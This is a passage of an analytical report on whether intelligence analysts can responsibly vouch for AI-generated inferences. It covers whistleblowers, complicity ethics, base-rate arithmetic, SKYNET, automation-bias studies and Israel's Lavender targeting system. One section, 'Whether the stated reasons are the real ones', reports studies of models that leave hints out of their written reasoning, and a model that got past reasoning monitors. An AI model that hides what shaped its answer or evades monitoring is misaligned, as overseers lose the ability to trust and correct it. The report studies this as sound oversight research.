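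Prosecutors charged Drake in 2010 with ten felonies that together carried up to 35 years in prison, five of them under the Espionage Act. They dropped all ten in June 2011, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for misusing the NSA's computer system, according to CyberWire's *The Whistleblower*, and went to work in an Apple store.

### Edward Snowden

Snowden was a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii. Frontline's *Privacy Lost* recounts how he downloaded a huge store of top-secret files and flew to Hong Kong in May 2013. He objected that the agency had built the means to watch nearly everyone without the public ever having the chance to decide whether it wanted this. The first document journalists published was a surveillance court order requiring Verizon to hand over the records of all its customers' calls every day. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised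 this collection of call records, and Congress ended it the same year.

Snowden lives in Russia and still faces charges under the Espionage Act. The House intelligence committee said in 2016 that most of the files he took had nothing to do with anyone's privacy. Loomis admires his courage but thinks he released far too much, and says he could simply have shown the court order to Senator Wyden. That would probably have achieved little, because Wyden already knew about the programme but was not allowed to tell the public. In March 2013 he had asked the Director of National Intelligence in an open hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, and the director said no.

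### The 43 from Unit 8200

In September 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200 wrote to Israel's prime minister that they would no longer take part in actions against Palestinians (Institute for Palestine Studies, *Open letter to Prime Minister Netanyahu*, 2014). They said the unit did not distinguish between Palestinians who were involved in violence and those who were not. They also said the information it gathered harmed innocent people, and that military courts used it as secret evidence that defendants could not answer. They did not mention software, and they did not object to all intelligence work. One of them, D., a former captain, told the Guardian that he supported much of what the unit did elsewhere.

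In *Interview on their letter of Refusal*, a conversation reprinted by the Institute for Palestine Studies (2015), a signatory called A. said the only limit on surveillance was resources. Another, N., said an 18-year-old soldier could decide whom to watch. A third, Gilad, told VICE (2016) that there was no legal procedure and no lawyer to consult, and that it was "a matter of pressing the button". Several signatories described looking for people with cancer, debts or a secret sexual orientation, because Israel could press them to become informers.

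N. also described watching a strike in Gaza after the unit had identified a figure in an orchard as its target. When the smoke cleared, she saw a mother running towards the body, which was a child's. Levy, in *Intel troops*, quotes her on who was to blame: "Everyone shirks responsibility." After a 2002 strike killed a Hamas commander and 14 other people, the head of the air force assured his pilots that they had done nothing wrong, since they did not see the full intelligence picture. The intelligence soldiers did see it, but told themselves that they only passed on information.

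The unit taught its recruits something similar. In 2003 a junior officer known as Lieutenant A. had orders to report when people were inside a building in Gaza, so that the air force could bomb it in reply to an attack in Tel Aviv. The signatories say it did not matter who the people were. He refused, and the army called off the strike and removed him from his post. The army says he misunderstood an order meant to make sure the building was empty.

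Instructors used the case to teach that an intelligence soldier can never receive a manifestly unlawful order, because he does not pull the trigger. In Maarav's *Sensation of Power* (2020), a signatory called Gal admits to having taught this lesson. Gal had come to think that the system leaves everyone unable to judge. The pilot in the 2002 strike said he would not have flown if he had known what the intelligence side perhaps knew.

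More than 200 other veterans of the unit responded with their own letter. JTA's *IDF, fellow reservists condemn refusal letter* (2014) reported that they were "ashamed" of the signatories and wrote that reservists should put politics aside when the army calls them up. They added that the unit's work had often saved lives on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli intelligence reservists decry treatment of Palestinians*. The army said it had "no record" of the specific violations, according to The Independent's *Ex-Israeli intelligence unit refuse 'to harm innocent Palestinians'*, and its chief spokesman promised serious disciplinary action.

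In January 2015 the unit's commander dismissed all 43 from the reserves and told them they had "crossed a red line", according to The Forward's *Israel Unit Boots Veterans Who Refused To Spy on Palestinians*. Outsiders cannot check either side's account of individual operations. But the two letters conflict less than their writers supposed, because the same unit can stop a bombing and also help to blackmail a sick man's brother-in-law.

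The refusal had limited weight in Israel. Brookings' *Israeli Intelligence Veterans Refusal Letter* predicts that the letter would matter less than earlier ones from pilots and ground troops, because Israelis respect people who have been in combat and see Unit 8200 as a comfortable posting.

### The American drone programme

Daniel Hale was an Air Force signals intelligence analyst at Bagram in Afghanistan in 2012. He located mobile phones that the military believed belonged to enemy fighters, so that a drone crew could find whoever was carrying them. In the 2016 documentary *National Bird*, he said he was most disturbed that he could not find out whether the people he had helped to kill or capture were civilians.

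Hale later leaked documents that The Intercept published in 2015. They showed that during one five-month period of an operation in Afghanistan, nearly 90% of the people killed in airstrikes were not the intended targets. Some of these people may have been fighters standing near the target rather than civilians. The documents also showed that the military recorded unidentified men it had killed as enemies unless evidence turned up that they were not. An agency that records unidentified dead this way cannot learn how often its inferences are wrong. Hale pleaded guilty to one charge under the Espionage Act, and in July 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison.

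Lisa Ling, a former Air Force technical sergeant who appears in the same film, worked on the network that carries drone footage and other data to analysts around the world. She objected to its scale. A commendation for her work mentions 121,000 insurgent targets identified in two years. That is about 166 a day, and nobody in her position could have known much about any of them.

### The report that Brian Jones could not see

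Brian Jones is the clearest example of an analyst who refused to vouch for something he could not check, though his case did not involve surveillance or computers. He ran the branch of Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff that studied chemical and biological weapons. In September 2002 the government was about to publish a dossier stating that Iraq was still producing these weapons, but Jones's staff had not seen strong enough evidence for that. His superiors told him that MI6 had a new report that settled the matter but was too sensitive to show him.

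Jones wrote a memo recording his reservations, but the government published the dossier anyway. MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the source. A year later, Lord Butler's official review concluded that Jones's experts should have been allowed to see the report.

Jones stayed in his job until he retired, and he disputed a few sentences, not a policy. Still, his position resembled that of the analyst in the freight agent case. Each was given a confidently stated conclusion from a source they could not question, and colleagues said it was good enough. But somebody could have shown Jones the report, while nobody can show her why the model put the freight agent in the network.

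Hale's case and Gal's remark about the pilot partly raise the same problem. Hale could not find out whether his own work had been right. The NSA veterans, Snowden and the 43 mostly knew what their agencies were doing and objected because of it.

Some of the more recent objections concern wars. Harrison Mann, an army major at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said in May 2024 that he had resigned because his work, however marginal, had contributed to American support for Israel's campaign in Gaza. In April 2025, about 250 reservists and veterans of Unit 8200 called for an end to the war to bring the hostages home. The Israeli officers who have described AI systems that identified suspects address this report's subject more directly, but they spoke anonymously to journalists instead of signing a letter.

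### How much blame an analyst bears

The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) offers the best support for the objection to limitless surveillance. It argues that people are unfree if somebody can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. Gal made much the same point about Palestinians, who know that the army could expose their lives at any moment. The objection is about missing rules, so independent approval and review would largely answer it. Where those are absent, AI makes the objection more pressing, because if resources were the only limit on the unit, as A. said, software that can monitor every call removes most of that limit.

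Unit 8200's instructors taught that a person who only supplies information is not responsible for what others do with it. A former member of the unit who had not signed the letter rejected this, telling +972 Magazine in *IDF's 'start-up nation' reservists refuse to serve the occupation* that sitting at a screen was no different from dropping a bomb.

Most philosophers who write about complicity would put her view less strongly. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree that depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the helper contributed, what she knew or should have known, and whether she shared the wrongdoer's aim. Lieutenant A. would have been deeply complicit, because the strike needed his signal and he knew what it was for. Ling's contribution to any one death was far smaller, and she knew much less about it.

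An analyst who reports the freight agent as a member of a missile network falls somewhere between them. Her report may be the main reason a port seizes his cargo or a partner service arrests him. She does not want to harm an innocent man, but she knows she could not check the claim, and that counts against her if the claim turns out to be false.

N.'s complaint that everyone shirks responsibility describes what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. A thought experiment in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows why people cannot excuse themselves on the grounds that their own contribution was tiny. A thousand torturers each press a button that raises the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Every victim ends up in agony, yet no torturer has made anyone noticeably worse off. Parfit concludes that each torturer still acts wrongly,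 because each knows that together they inflict terrible pain.

Christopher Kutz reaches a similar conclusion in *Complicity* (2000) from the bombing of Dresden, where any single crew could have stayed at home without changing the result. In his view, people are accountable for what they knowingly take part in, whether or not they made a difference. So when the pilot blames the intelligence and the intelligence soldier blames the pilot, both are still accountable, but nobody has the job of looking at the whole operation and stopping it.

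Learning machines may create a different problem, which is that nobody is responsible for some of their errors. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people can fairly be blamed only for what they can control and foresee, and that nobody can foresee everything a self-learning system will do. If a model wrongly links the freight agent to the network, its supplier did not intend the error, the agency could not have predicted it and the analyst could not have detected it.

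That argument is weaker than it seems. Whoever chose to use the tool knew that nobody could audit its conclusions, and can be blamed for that choice even without having predicted the harm. But part of the gap remains. An official who approves a tool with a 5% error rate accepts that some people will be wrongly flagged, but he has not decided anything about this freight agent, and perhaps nobody has.

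In practice, the blame may fall on whoever signed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She was describing pilots and other operators who are blamed when automated systems they barely controlled fail.

These analysts object to being asked to vouch for what they cannot verify. Analysts routinely vouch for things they have not checked, but they can often rely on someone who has. An analyst who reads no Russian, for example, relies on a translator who has heard the call and stands behind that translation, and she can ask him about a word if she doubts it. When she signs a model's inference, nobody else has judged that conclusion. At most, the supplier has vouched for how well the model does on average.

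She has an option that Lieutenant A. did not, because American standards allow her to report the inference with low confidence and explain why. The complaint becomes serious when a superior tells her to leave out the caveat, or when she knows it will be dropped before the report reaches the general. She would then be refusing to sign one paragraph, which is a much smaller step than refusing to serve.

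### Refusing, leaving and staying

The veterans who answered the 43 made a serious argument that an army soon cannot rely on anyone if its soldiers choose their missions by their politics. If left-wing soldiers may refuse to spy on Palestinians, right-wing soldiers may refuse to evacuate settlers, as some did when Israel left Gaza in 2005. The 43 had partly anticipated this by refusing only one kind of work, but their refusal still rested on a view of the occupation that most of their colleagues did not share. The argument does not apply to someone like Jones, because analysts of any politics can decline to confirm what they have not been able to check.

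Another reply is that people with scruples should stay, since someone without them will otherwise take the job. Bernard Williams discussed this in 1973 with the example of George, a chemist who hates chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he turns it down, it will go to a man who will do the work more eagerly. Williams thought George might still be right to refuse, because a person's deepest commitments are not just one more item to weigh against the results.

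The results in these cases favour staying, at least for a while. The NSA's warrantless programme carried on without Binney and Wiebe, whereas Lieutenant A. stopped an airstrike because he was at his desk when the order came. A friend of Gal's in the unit, who was gay himself, never reported that someone he was listening to was gay, although he had orders to. Nobody found out, because he was the only person who had heard the call.

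AI would make that kind of quiet refusal much harder. If software transcribes every call and flags each mention of an illness, a debt or a lover, the detail reaches the file whether or not the listener approves. Listeners who could once leave such details out without telling anyone would have to either go along or object openly.

### What the official channels offered

Drake used the lawful channels that officials often say he and Snowden should have used. He went to his boss, then to the agency's lawyer, then to congressional staff and then to an inspector general. Frontline (2014) adds that Wiebe and his colleagues approached the inspectors general of the Justice Department and the Pentagon.

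The Pentagon's auditors took their complaint seriously and spent more than two years on it. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER And THINTHREAD Systems* (2004) records that many interviewees asked not to be named "for fear of management reprisal". The NSA rejected two of the auditors' six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part. Loomis thinks the report was quite favourable to ThinThread, but estimates that censors blacked out at least 95% of the public version. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, alleged in 2016 that colleagues there had helped the Justice Department identify Drake, whose name they were supposed to protect.

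Under the main American law on such complaints, passed in 1998, an intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. These deadlines do not always hold in practice. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine that the inspector general had found both credible and urgent.

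The committees may also have trouble understanding what they receive. Binney thinks intelligence officials have fed Congress "technobabble" for decades, and a dispute about embeddings would give those officials more opportunity to do so. Protection against reprisals came late. President Obama ordered it in 2012 and Congress put it into law in 2014, but contractors, as Snowden had been, were not covered until 2018. Intelligence employees still generally cannot sue over retaliation.

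Unit 8200 required soldiers to speak up when something troubled them, which it called a "personal duty to report". During the Gaza war of 2008, N. told her officer that she thought an airstrike on a police parade was immoral. He agreed to pass her view up the chain, but she never got an answer. A. told Levy that the duty sometimes served only to protect the commanders.

The 2016 Act lets British staff take concerns to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner without breaching their duty of confidence. If they go to the press, the Official Secrets Act gives them no public interest defence. Katharine Gun, a GCHQ translator, leaked an NSA request for help with spying on United Nations diplomats before the Iraq war. She escaped trial only because prosecutors dropped the case in 2004.

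These channels suit someone who has seen a crime better than the analyst with the freight agent, whom they suit rather badly. The 1998 law covers a "serious or flagrant" problem or violation in an intelligence activity and excludes differences of opinion about public policy. One doubtful paragraph about a man who ships machine parts would hardly count as flagrant. Evidence that the tool had mislabelled hundreds of people might, but she would have to audit the tool to gather it.

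## Do analysts catch a system's errors? Evidence from experiments

The case for keeping the existing rules depends on analysts usually noticing when a tool is wrong. This is hard because the people an agency is looking for are rare, so even an accurate tool may flag far more innocent people than guilty ones.

### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose an agency runs a classifier on a million people, 100 of whom belong to missile networks. It detects 90% of the members and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That gives 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false positives, so only 8% of the flags are right. The supplier could still truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy, because the classifier correctly ignores nearly everyone. In general, the share of flags that are right is

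dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of the population who are targets (0.0001 here), d is the share of targets the classifier detects, and f is the share of everyone else it wrongly flags.

An analyst now reviews the flags. If she removes half of the false ones and none of the true ones, 90 of the remaining 590 are right, or 15%. She would have to remove 91% of the false flags before a flag was as likely to be right as wrong. Being suspicious of every flag does not help much. If she discards half of the false flags but also 45% of the true ones, only 9% of those left are right, and the agency has missed about half of the network. Whether she is a useful check depends on both how many false flags she removes and how many true ones she keeps.

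The agency could make a larger share of the flags correct by running the classifier on fewer people. If 20 of the buyer's 1,000 contacts are members, the same error rates give 18 correct flags and one false flag. But his other contacts include people like the freight agent, who resemble members more than the general public does. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of the non-members instead of 0.1%, slightly more than half of the flags are wrong again.

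### SKYNET

The best-documented real example is SKYNET, an NSA programme of about 2012 that looked for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani mobile phone records. According to a leaked presentation, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), the programme scanned about 55 million phones for people who travelled and made calls the way couriers did. Its engineers used a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote. They had records for only seven known couriers, which they compared with those of 100,000 random phones that they assumed belonged to nobody of interest. They held back one courier at a time and tested whether the classifier, trained on the other six, could find him.

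With the threshold set so that it missed half of the couriers, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. That would be about 99,000 of the 55 million, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). The engineers then added phones from NSA reports that mentioned couriers, which cut the rate to 0.008%, or about 4,400 phones.

The share of those flags that would be right depends on the number of couriers, which the slides do not give. If there were 1,000, the classifier would find 500 of them. About 0.5% of its flags would be right at the higher error rate and 10% at the lower one. A reviewer who removed half of the false flags would raise the 10% to 19%. The 50% detection rate is itself uncertain, because a test on seven people is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

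The NSA called these results preliminary, and the slides focus on the top of the ranking, which was short enough for an analyst to read. The agency was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one monitored phone. The classifier therefore did much better than chance, but the slides don't show who used most of the other 479 phones.

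One high scorer was Ahmed Zaidan, a journalist for Al Jazeera. A writer for about:intel, a website on surveillance policy, argues that this was not a technical error, because a reporter who covers the Taliban and al-Qaeda travels and communicates much as a courier does. The slide lists Zaidan as a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied, and also names his employer. His job offered an innocent explanation for his travels, but nothing on the slide suggests that whoever prepared it considered this.

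Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* recounts a dispute over the programme. The data scientist Patrick Ball attacked its methods, while Martin Robbins of the Guardian challenged press accounts that linked it to deaths from drone strikes. The slides, which do not mention strikes, show what the NSA was testing in 2012. Today's classifiers are probably much better, but couriers are still rare.

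### Following wrong advice

Automation bias would make the reviewer's job even harder. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured it in a military task with 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The researchers then showed them a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and said it came from either an AI or a human analyst. In most rounds, participants could then change their answer.

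People changed their answers 23% of the time. The chance of switching after the AI's advice was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little, and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity may therefore be riskier than none, though the differences are modest and some of the switches were to correct answers.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. Across all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. From their model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8%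 for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

Both groups also failed to switch to a correct recommendation in about 45% of the rounds. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The figure is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of rounds, it seems to include cases in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to change.

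The cadets' result is encouraging, but training may not fully explain it. The cadets took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used an LLM. In the easier rounds, participants could also check the advice by looking at a picture of the aircraft, but an analyst who has to decide whether the freight agent knew about the missiles has no picture to check.

Soldiers may also distrust AI too much. "Black Box Warfare" tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). It found strong aversion to the algorithm, despite widespread fears of automation bias, especially when a strike threatened many civilians. But people may be more careful when they know that researchers are studying their decisions, and journalists have reported that reviews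 took about 20 seconds with Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. Being generally reluctant to accept recommendations also does not mean that people can pick out the wrong ones.

Rejecting good advice can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

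More accurate tools may not solve the problem, because people check a tool less when it is nearly always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen a program translate 500 calls correctly is unlikely to listen closely to the next one.

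### What happens when working analysts use AI

Cadets and members of the public are imperfect stand-ins for intelligence analysts, who have years of experience and know their subject. Publicly reported experiments with intelligence analysts using LLM assistants are scarce, if any exist. Rheault et al. (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed research on AI for investigators who work from public sources. They call human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of such systems. The only directly relevant test they found asked ten experts to judge authentic and fabricated reports about computer threats. The experts accepted the fabricated reports as often as the authentic ones. Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the test involved deliberate deception rather than a tool's unintended errors.

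Security analysts, who investigate possible break-ins to a company's computers, do similar work. They sort through many alerts, most of them harmless, and write up the few that matter. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study in which 18 of them worked with LLM summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries the LLM wrote on its own often left out critical details or got facts wrong. When analysts wrote them with the LLM, the work took less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent. This is fairly good evidence that analysts improve summaries they help write, but weaker evidence about analysts who only have to approve a finished summary at the end of a shift.

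Another study followed 45 security analysts at one organisation for ten months and examined their 3,090 questions to GPT-4. The analysts mostly used it to look things up and edit text, and made the important decisions themselves. About 31% of the questions asked what a computer command did, and 22% asked for help with writing. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) notes that the study did not measure whether the analysts' investigations became more accurate. Analysts can check what a command does by running it, so they were using the LLM where its mistakes were easy to catch.

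The most worrying result comes from financial analysts, whose job is closer to writing intelligence reports. They read many sources and predict how a company will perform, and the company later publishes its results, so researchers can check the predictions. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) used the 2023 launch of an AI platform by FactSet, a financial data company, as a natural experiment. Reports by analysts who adopted the platform drew on 40% more distinct sources, covered 34% more topics and used 25% more advanced methods, but the analysts' forecast errors rose by 59%.

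In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of combining so much varied information, since the effect was worse for analysts with a heavy workload. The analysts chose whether to adopt the tool, so the study cannot rule out other causes as firmly as a randomised trial could, though the researchers checked that the effect was specific to FactSet's AI. The models of 2023 were also much weaker than today's. Even so, a supervisor who judged these reports by how thorough they looked would have concluded that the tool was helping. Intelligence agencies often have to judge reports that way, because they may never find out whether an inference was right, such as one about what a freight agent knew.

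Relying on a tool may also weaken the skills needed to check it. Fortune (2025) reported on a study of endoscopists at four Polish clinics who had been using AI to spot abnormalities during colonoscopies. The share of examinations without AI that found a precancerous growth fell from about 28% before the tool was introduced to 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the doctors may also have been busier in the later period. But a language analyst who reads transcripts for three years instead of listening to calls might well become worse at hearing that a buyer is lying.

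Some people inside the agencies share these concerns. In a research note published by the CIA (2026), Debora Pfaff of National Intelligence University argues that analysts short of time may accept AI-generated text uncritically, and that current rules give them no way to validate a machine's judgment. She wants agencies to record which parts of a report came from AI and, when an assessment turns out to be wrong, to investigate whether AI contributed to the error. Her note offers no experimental evidence, but it suggests that the agencies have not solved the problem in secret.

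An agency could measure how well its analysts catch errors by planting some. Airport scanners already test screeners in a similar way by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag. A supervisor could insert a false voice match or an unsupported sentence into one summary in fifty, count how many of these errors the analysts catch, and remove the rest before any summary leaves the building. The supervisor should also count how many correct conclusions the analysts reject.

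### Whether explanations help

Suppliers often respond to these worries by adding explanations to the tool's answers. Experiments suggest that an explanation can make people more likely to accept an answer without making them better at judging it.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people recruited online to act as hiring managers. For each candidate, they made a decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and then decided again. Some also saw a short or long version of the model's reasoning. In the second half of the experiment, participants received a score for each candidate's personality, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. This score was the best single predictor of who should be hired.

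Participants should have overruled the AI more often at that point, and they did, but less so if they could read its reasoning. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without the reasoning and about 81% of the time with either a short or a long version of it. The extra information improved their accuracy by 18.2% without the reasoning, 16.2% with the short version and 15.0% with the long one. The analyst could be in the same position if a customs officer has told her that the freight agent mostly ships tractor parts and the model lacks this information. A fluent paragraph from the model about the agent's contacts may lead her to give the officer's remark too little weight.

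How an AI explains its answer can affect whether people catch its errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked factual claims with different kinds of help from an AI. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict together did significantly worse than raters with no help. By the study's estimate, someone who would have been right 70% of the time unaided would be right only about 52% of the time with that help. Raters who got help without a verdict did not do significantly worse than unaided raters. An agency could therefore show an analyst the evidence, such as phone calls, and reveal the tool's conclusion only after she has written down her own.

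The evidence from professionals is more favourable to explanations. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph from National Intelligence University, found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI gave more explainable recommendations. They were also more accurate when they could choose how much explanation they saw, whichever level they picked. They said they relied on the AI more when it explained more, but their decisions showed that they did not. Agencies should therefore not rely only on analysts' own accounts of whether they check a tool's work. "Black Box Warfare" found that explanations made soldiers less averse to the algorithm, and concluded that explanations led soldiers to evaluate its advice more thoughtfully.

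An expert may get more from an explanation because she can compare it with what she already knows, whereas the hiring managers had only ten past decisions to learn from. If so, a description of how two voices match would help a trained phonetician but mostly reassure everyone else.

Telling people how often a tool is right may be more useful than either. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), members of the public judged from transcripts whether game show contestants were lying. Those who relied on a poor AI adviser did worse than they would have alone because they overestimated it. When the researchers disclosed its success rate, participants did as well as they would have alone. A good adviser helped with or without the disclosure. An analyst reading the buyer's calls has a similar task, but her agency can give her the tool's success rate only if it has tested the tool on cases with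 known answers.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can also mislead by leaving out what influenced the model's answer. Anthropic's researchers tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to A, the hint had probably changed its answer. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint.

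Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so length was not a sign of honesty. An intelligence file contains many potential hints. If a colleague has already labelled the freight agent a "probable network member", an LLM may base its conclusion on that label but write three paragraphs about his shipping patterns. The analyst would then mistake the LLM's conclusion for a second, independent opinion.

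These models are now old, and later work suggests that the result does not apply to every kind of reasoning. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with hints that a model could use only by working through several steps. The models nearly always wrote those steps down. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) found that a reader who sees a model's reasoning detects misbehaviour much better than one who sees only its answers and actions, and that longer reasoning is generally more revealing. A model can use a label or a remark in a file without working anything out, so it can most easily leave this kind of influence unmentioned.

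More capable models are not necessarily easier to check this way. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports that in some tests the model was better at getting past programs that monitor its reasoning. Written reasoning is still worth reading, because a mistake in it gives the analyst something to investigate. But evidence that the reasoning doesn't mention may still have influenced the answer. To find out whether it did, the analyst has to remove the label and run the question again.

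### Right once and right every time

Repeating a question is one of the few checks available to an analyst who cannot see inside a model. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, the average for the same five models fell to 86%.

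For every 100 questions, these models gave about three wrong answers on a single try, but they got about 14 questions wrong at least once over repeated tries. Asking again would expose many of the inconsistent answers, but not the consistent mistakes. Most of the errors involved interpreting images, so models may be more reliable on transcripts. However, a question about what a smuggler knew is much harder than anything in the exam. The researchers had also selected questions that some model had already failed. Their main point is that an ordinary benchmark measures a model at its best, whereas an analyst who signs a report also needs to know how badly it can perform.

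The way an analyst phrases a question may also change the model's answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) uses artificial data in which the researchers planted the truth to test separately whether a model can reach the right conclusion and whether it keeps to that conclusion under pressure. The paper warns that people who choose a model by its benchmark scores may end up with a less stable one. If an analyst tells the model that her superiors are confident the freight agent is guilty and asks it to look again, its agreement is very weak evidence of guilt.

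### Where people do better with AI

Many experiments find that people with AI outperform people without it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to work on real product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. An analyst who needs five possible explanations for the freight agent's calls might benefit in the same way. But a product idea can be good without being true, so the trial did not test whether people catch false statements.

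The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Measured against the better of the two, the combination tended to gain when people created something and lose when they made decisions. It also did better when the people were more accurate than the AI on their own, presumably because they could tell when to overrule it. The combination is therefore more promising for a veteran analyst using a mediocre classifier than for a junior analyst using an excellent LLM.

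But expertise does not guarantee a gain from AI help. MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) is an interview with Alex Moehring, a researcher who gave AI predictions to professional radiologists and to fact-checkers and got disappointing results with both groups.

People can also do better with AI while catching few of its errors. The Evidence-Based Investor describes three experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles and could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no assistant, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher when the model was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. At those rates, the assistant would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the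 time. An agency could therefore introduce an LLM and see its analysts' average accuracy improve even though they miss most of the model's mistakes.

Checking also takes time. Cooper (2024), an Army intelligence officer who wants analysts to use AI, concedes in *AI and Intelligence Analysis* that the need to double-check its work "calls into question the utility of this technology" in the near term. He expects the investment to prove worthwhile as models improve. If a summary of the freight agent's forty calls saves the analyst three hours, but checking it properly means spending three hours listening to the calls, she saves no time. Under pressure she will probably listen to only two or three, and may miss the call in which he asks what the parts are for.

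## What happened where systems named suspects

An Israeli intelligence officer told the journalist Yuval Abraham that, before authorising a bombing in Gaza, the officer normally spent about 20 seconds on a man whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant. By that account, an analyst who plays two or three of the freight agent's forty calls is still far more careful than the officer was. Abraham's *Lavender* (2024) draws on six unnamed officers, and the army disputes their account.

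### Lavender

The officers said Lavender gave nearly every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely that person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers trained it on data about known militants. It then searched for people with similar habits, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. The war drove most Gazans from their homes, so the last two habits were also common among civilians. Lavender's list of suspects had about 37,000 names at its longest.

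According to the officers, the 10% error figure comes from the army's own check. Early in the war, intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% had ties to a militant group. The army then approved wide use of the list. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. If the sample was 300, the true number could be between about 2,600 and 5,100.

The check may also have missed some mistakes. One officer who had worked with the engineers said the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. Lavender also made clearer errors, sometimes marking a man because he had the same nickname as a militant or was using a phone that had once belonged to one.

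The length of the list depended on the score at which commanders classed someone as a militant. One officer said that when they lowered that score, more police and civil defence workers appeared on the list.

Longreads (2024) quotes Abraham's finding that officers did not have to examine why the machine had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. They mainly confirmed that the target was male, because the armed wings had no women. That check would miss a man chosen by mistake, such as one who had inherited his cousin's phone. At 20 seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, compared with more than 18 years at an hour per name.

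Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked man came home, often to his family, according to The Conversation. Nordot, a news service, reports the officers' claim that the army allowed each strike on a junior Hamas member to kill 15 or 20 civilians, and a strike on a commander to kill as many as 100. Ten strikes on junior members would hit about one man whom Lavender had wrongly marked, while the rules would permit at least 150 civilian deaths. These limits don't show how many civilians died, but they suggest that a stricter limit would have protected civilians much more than a more accurate list.

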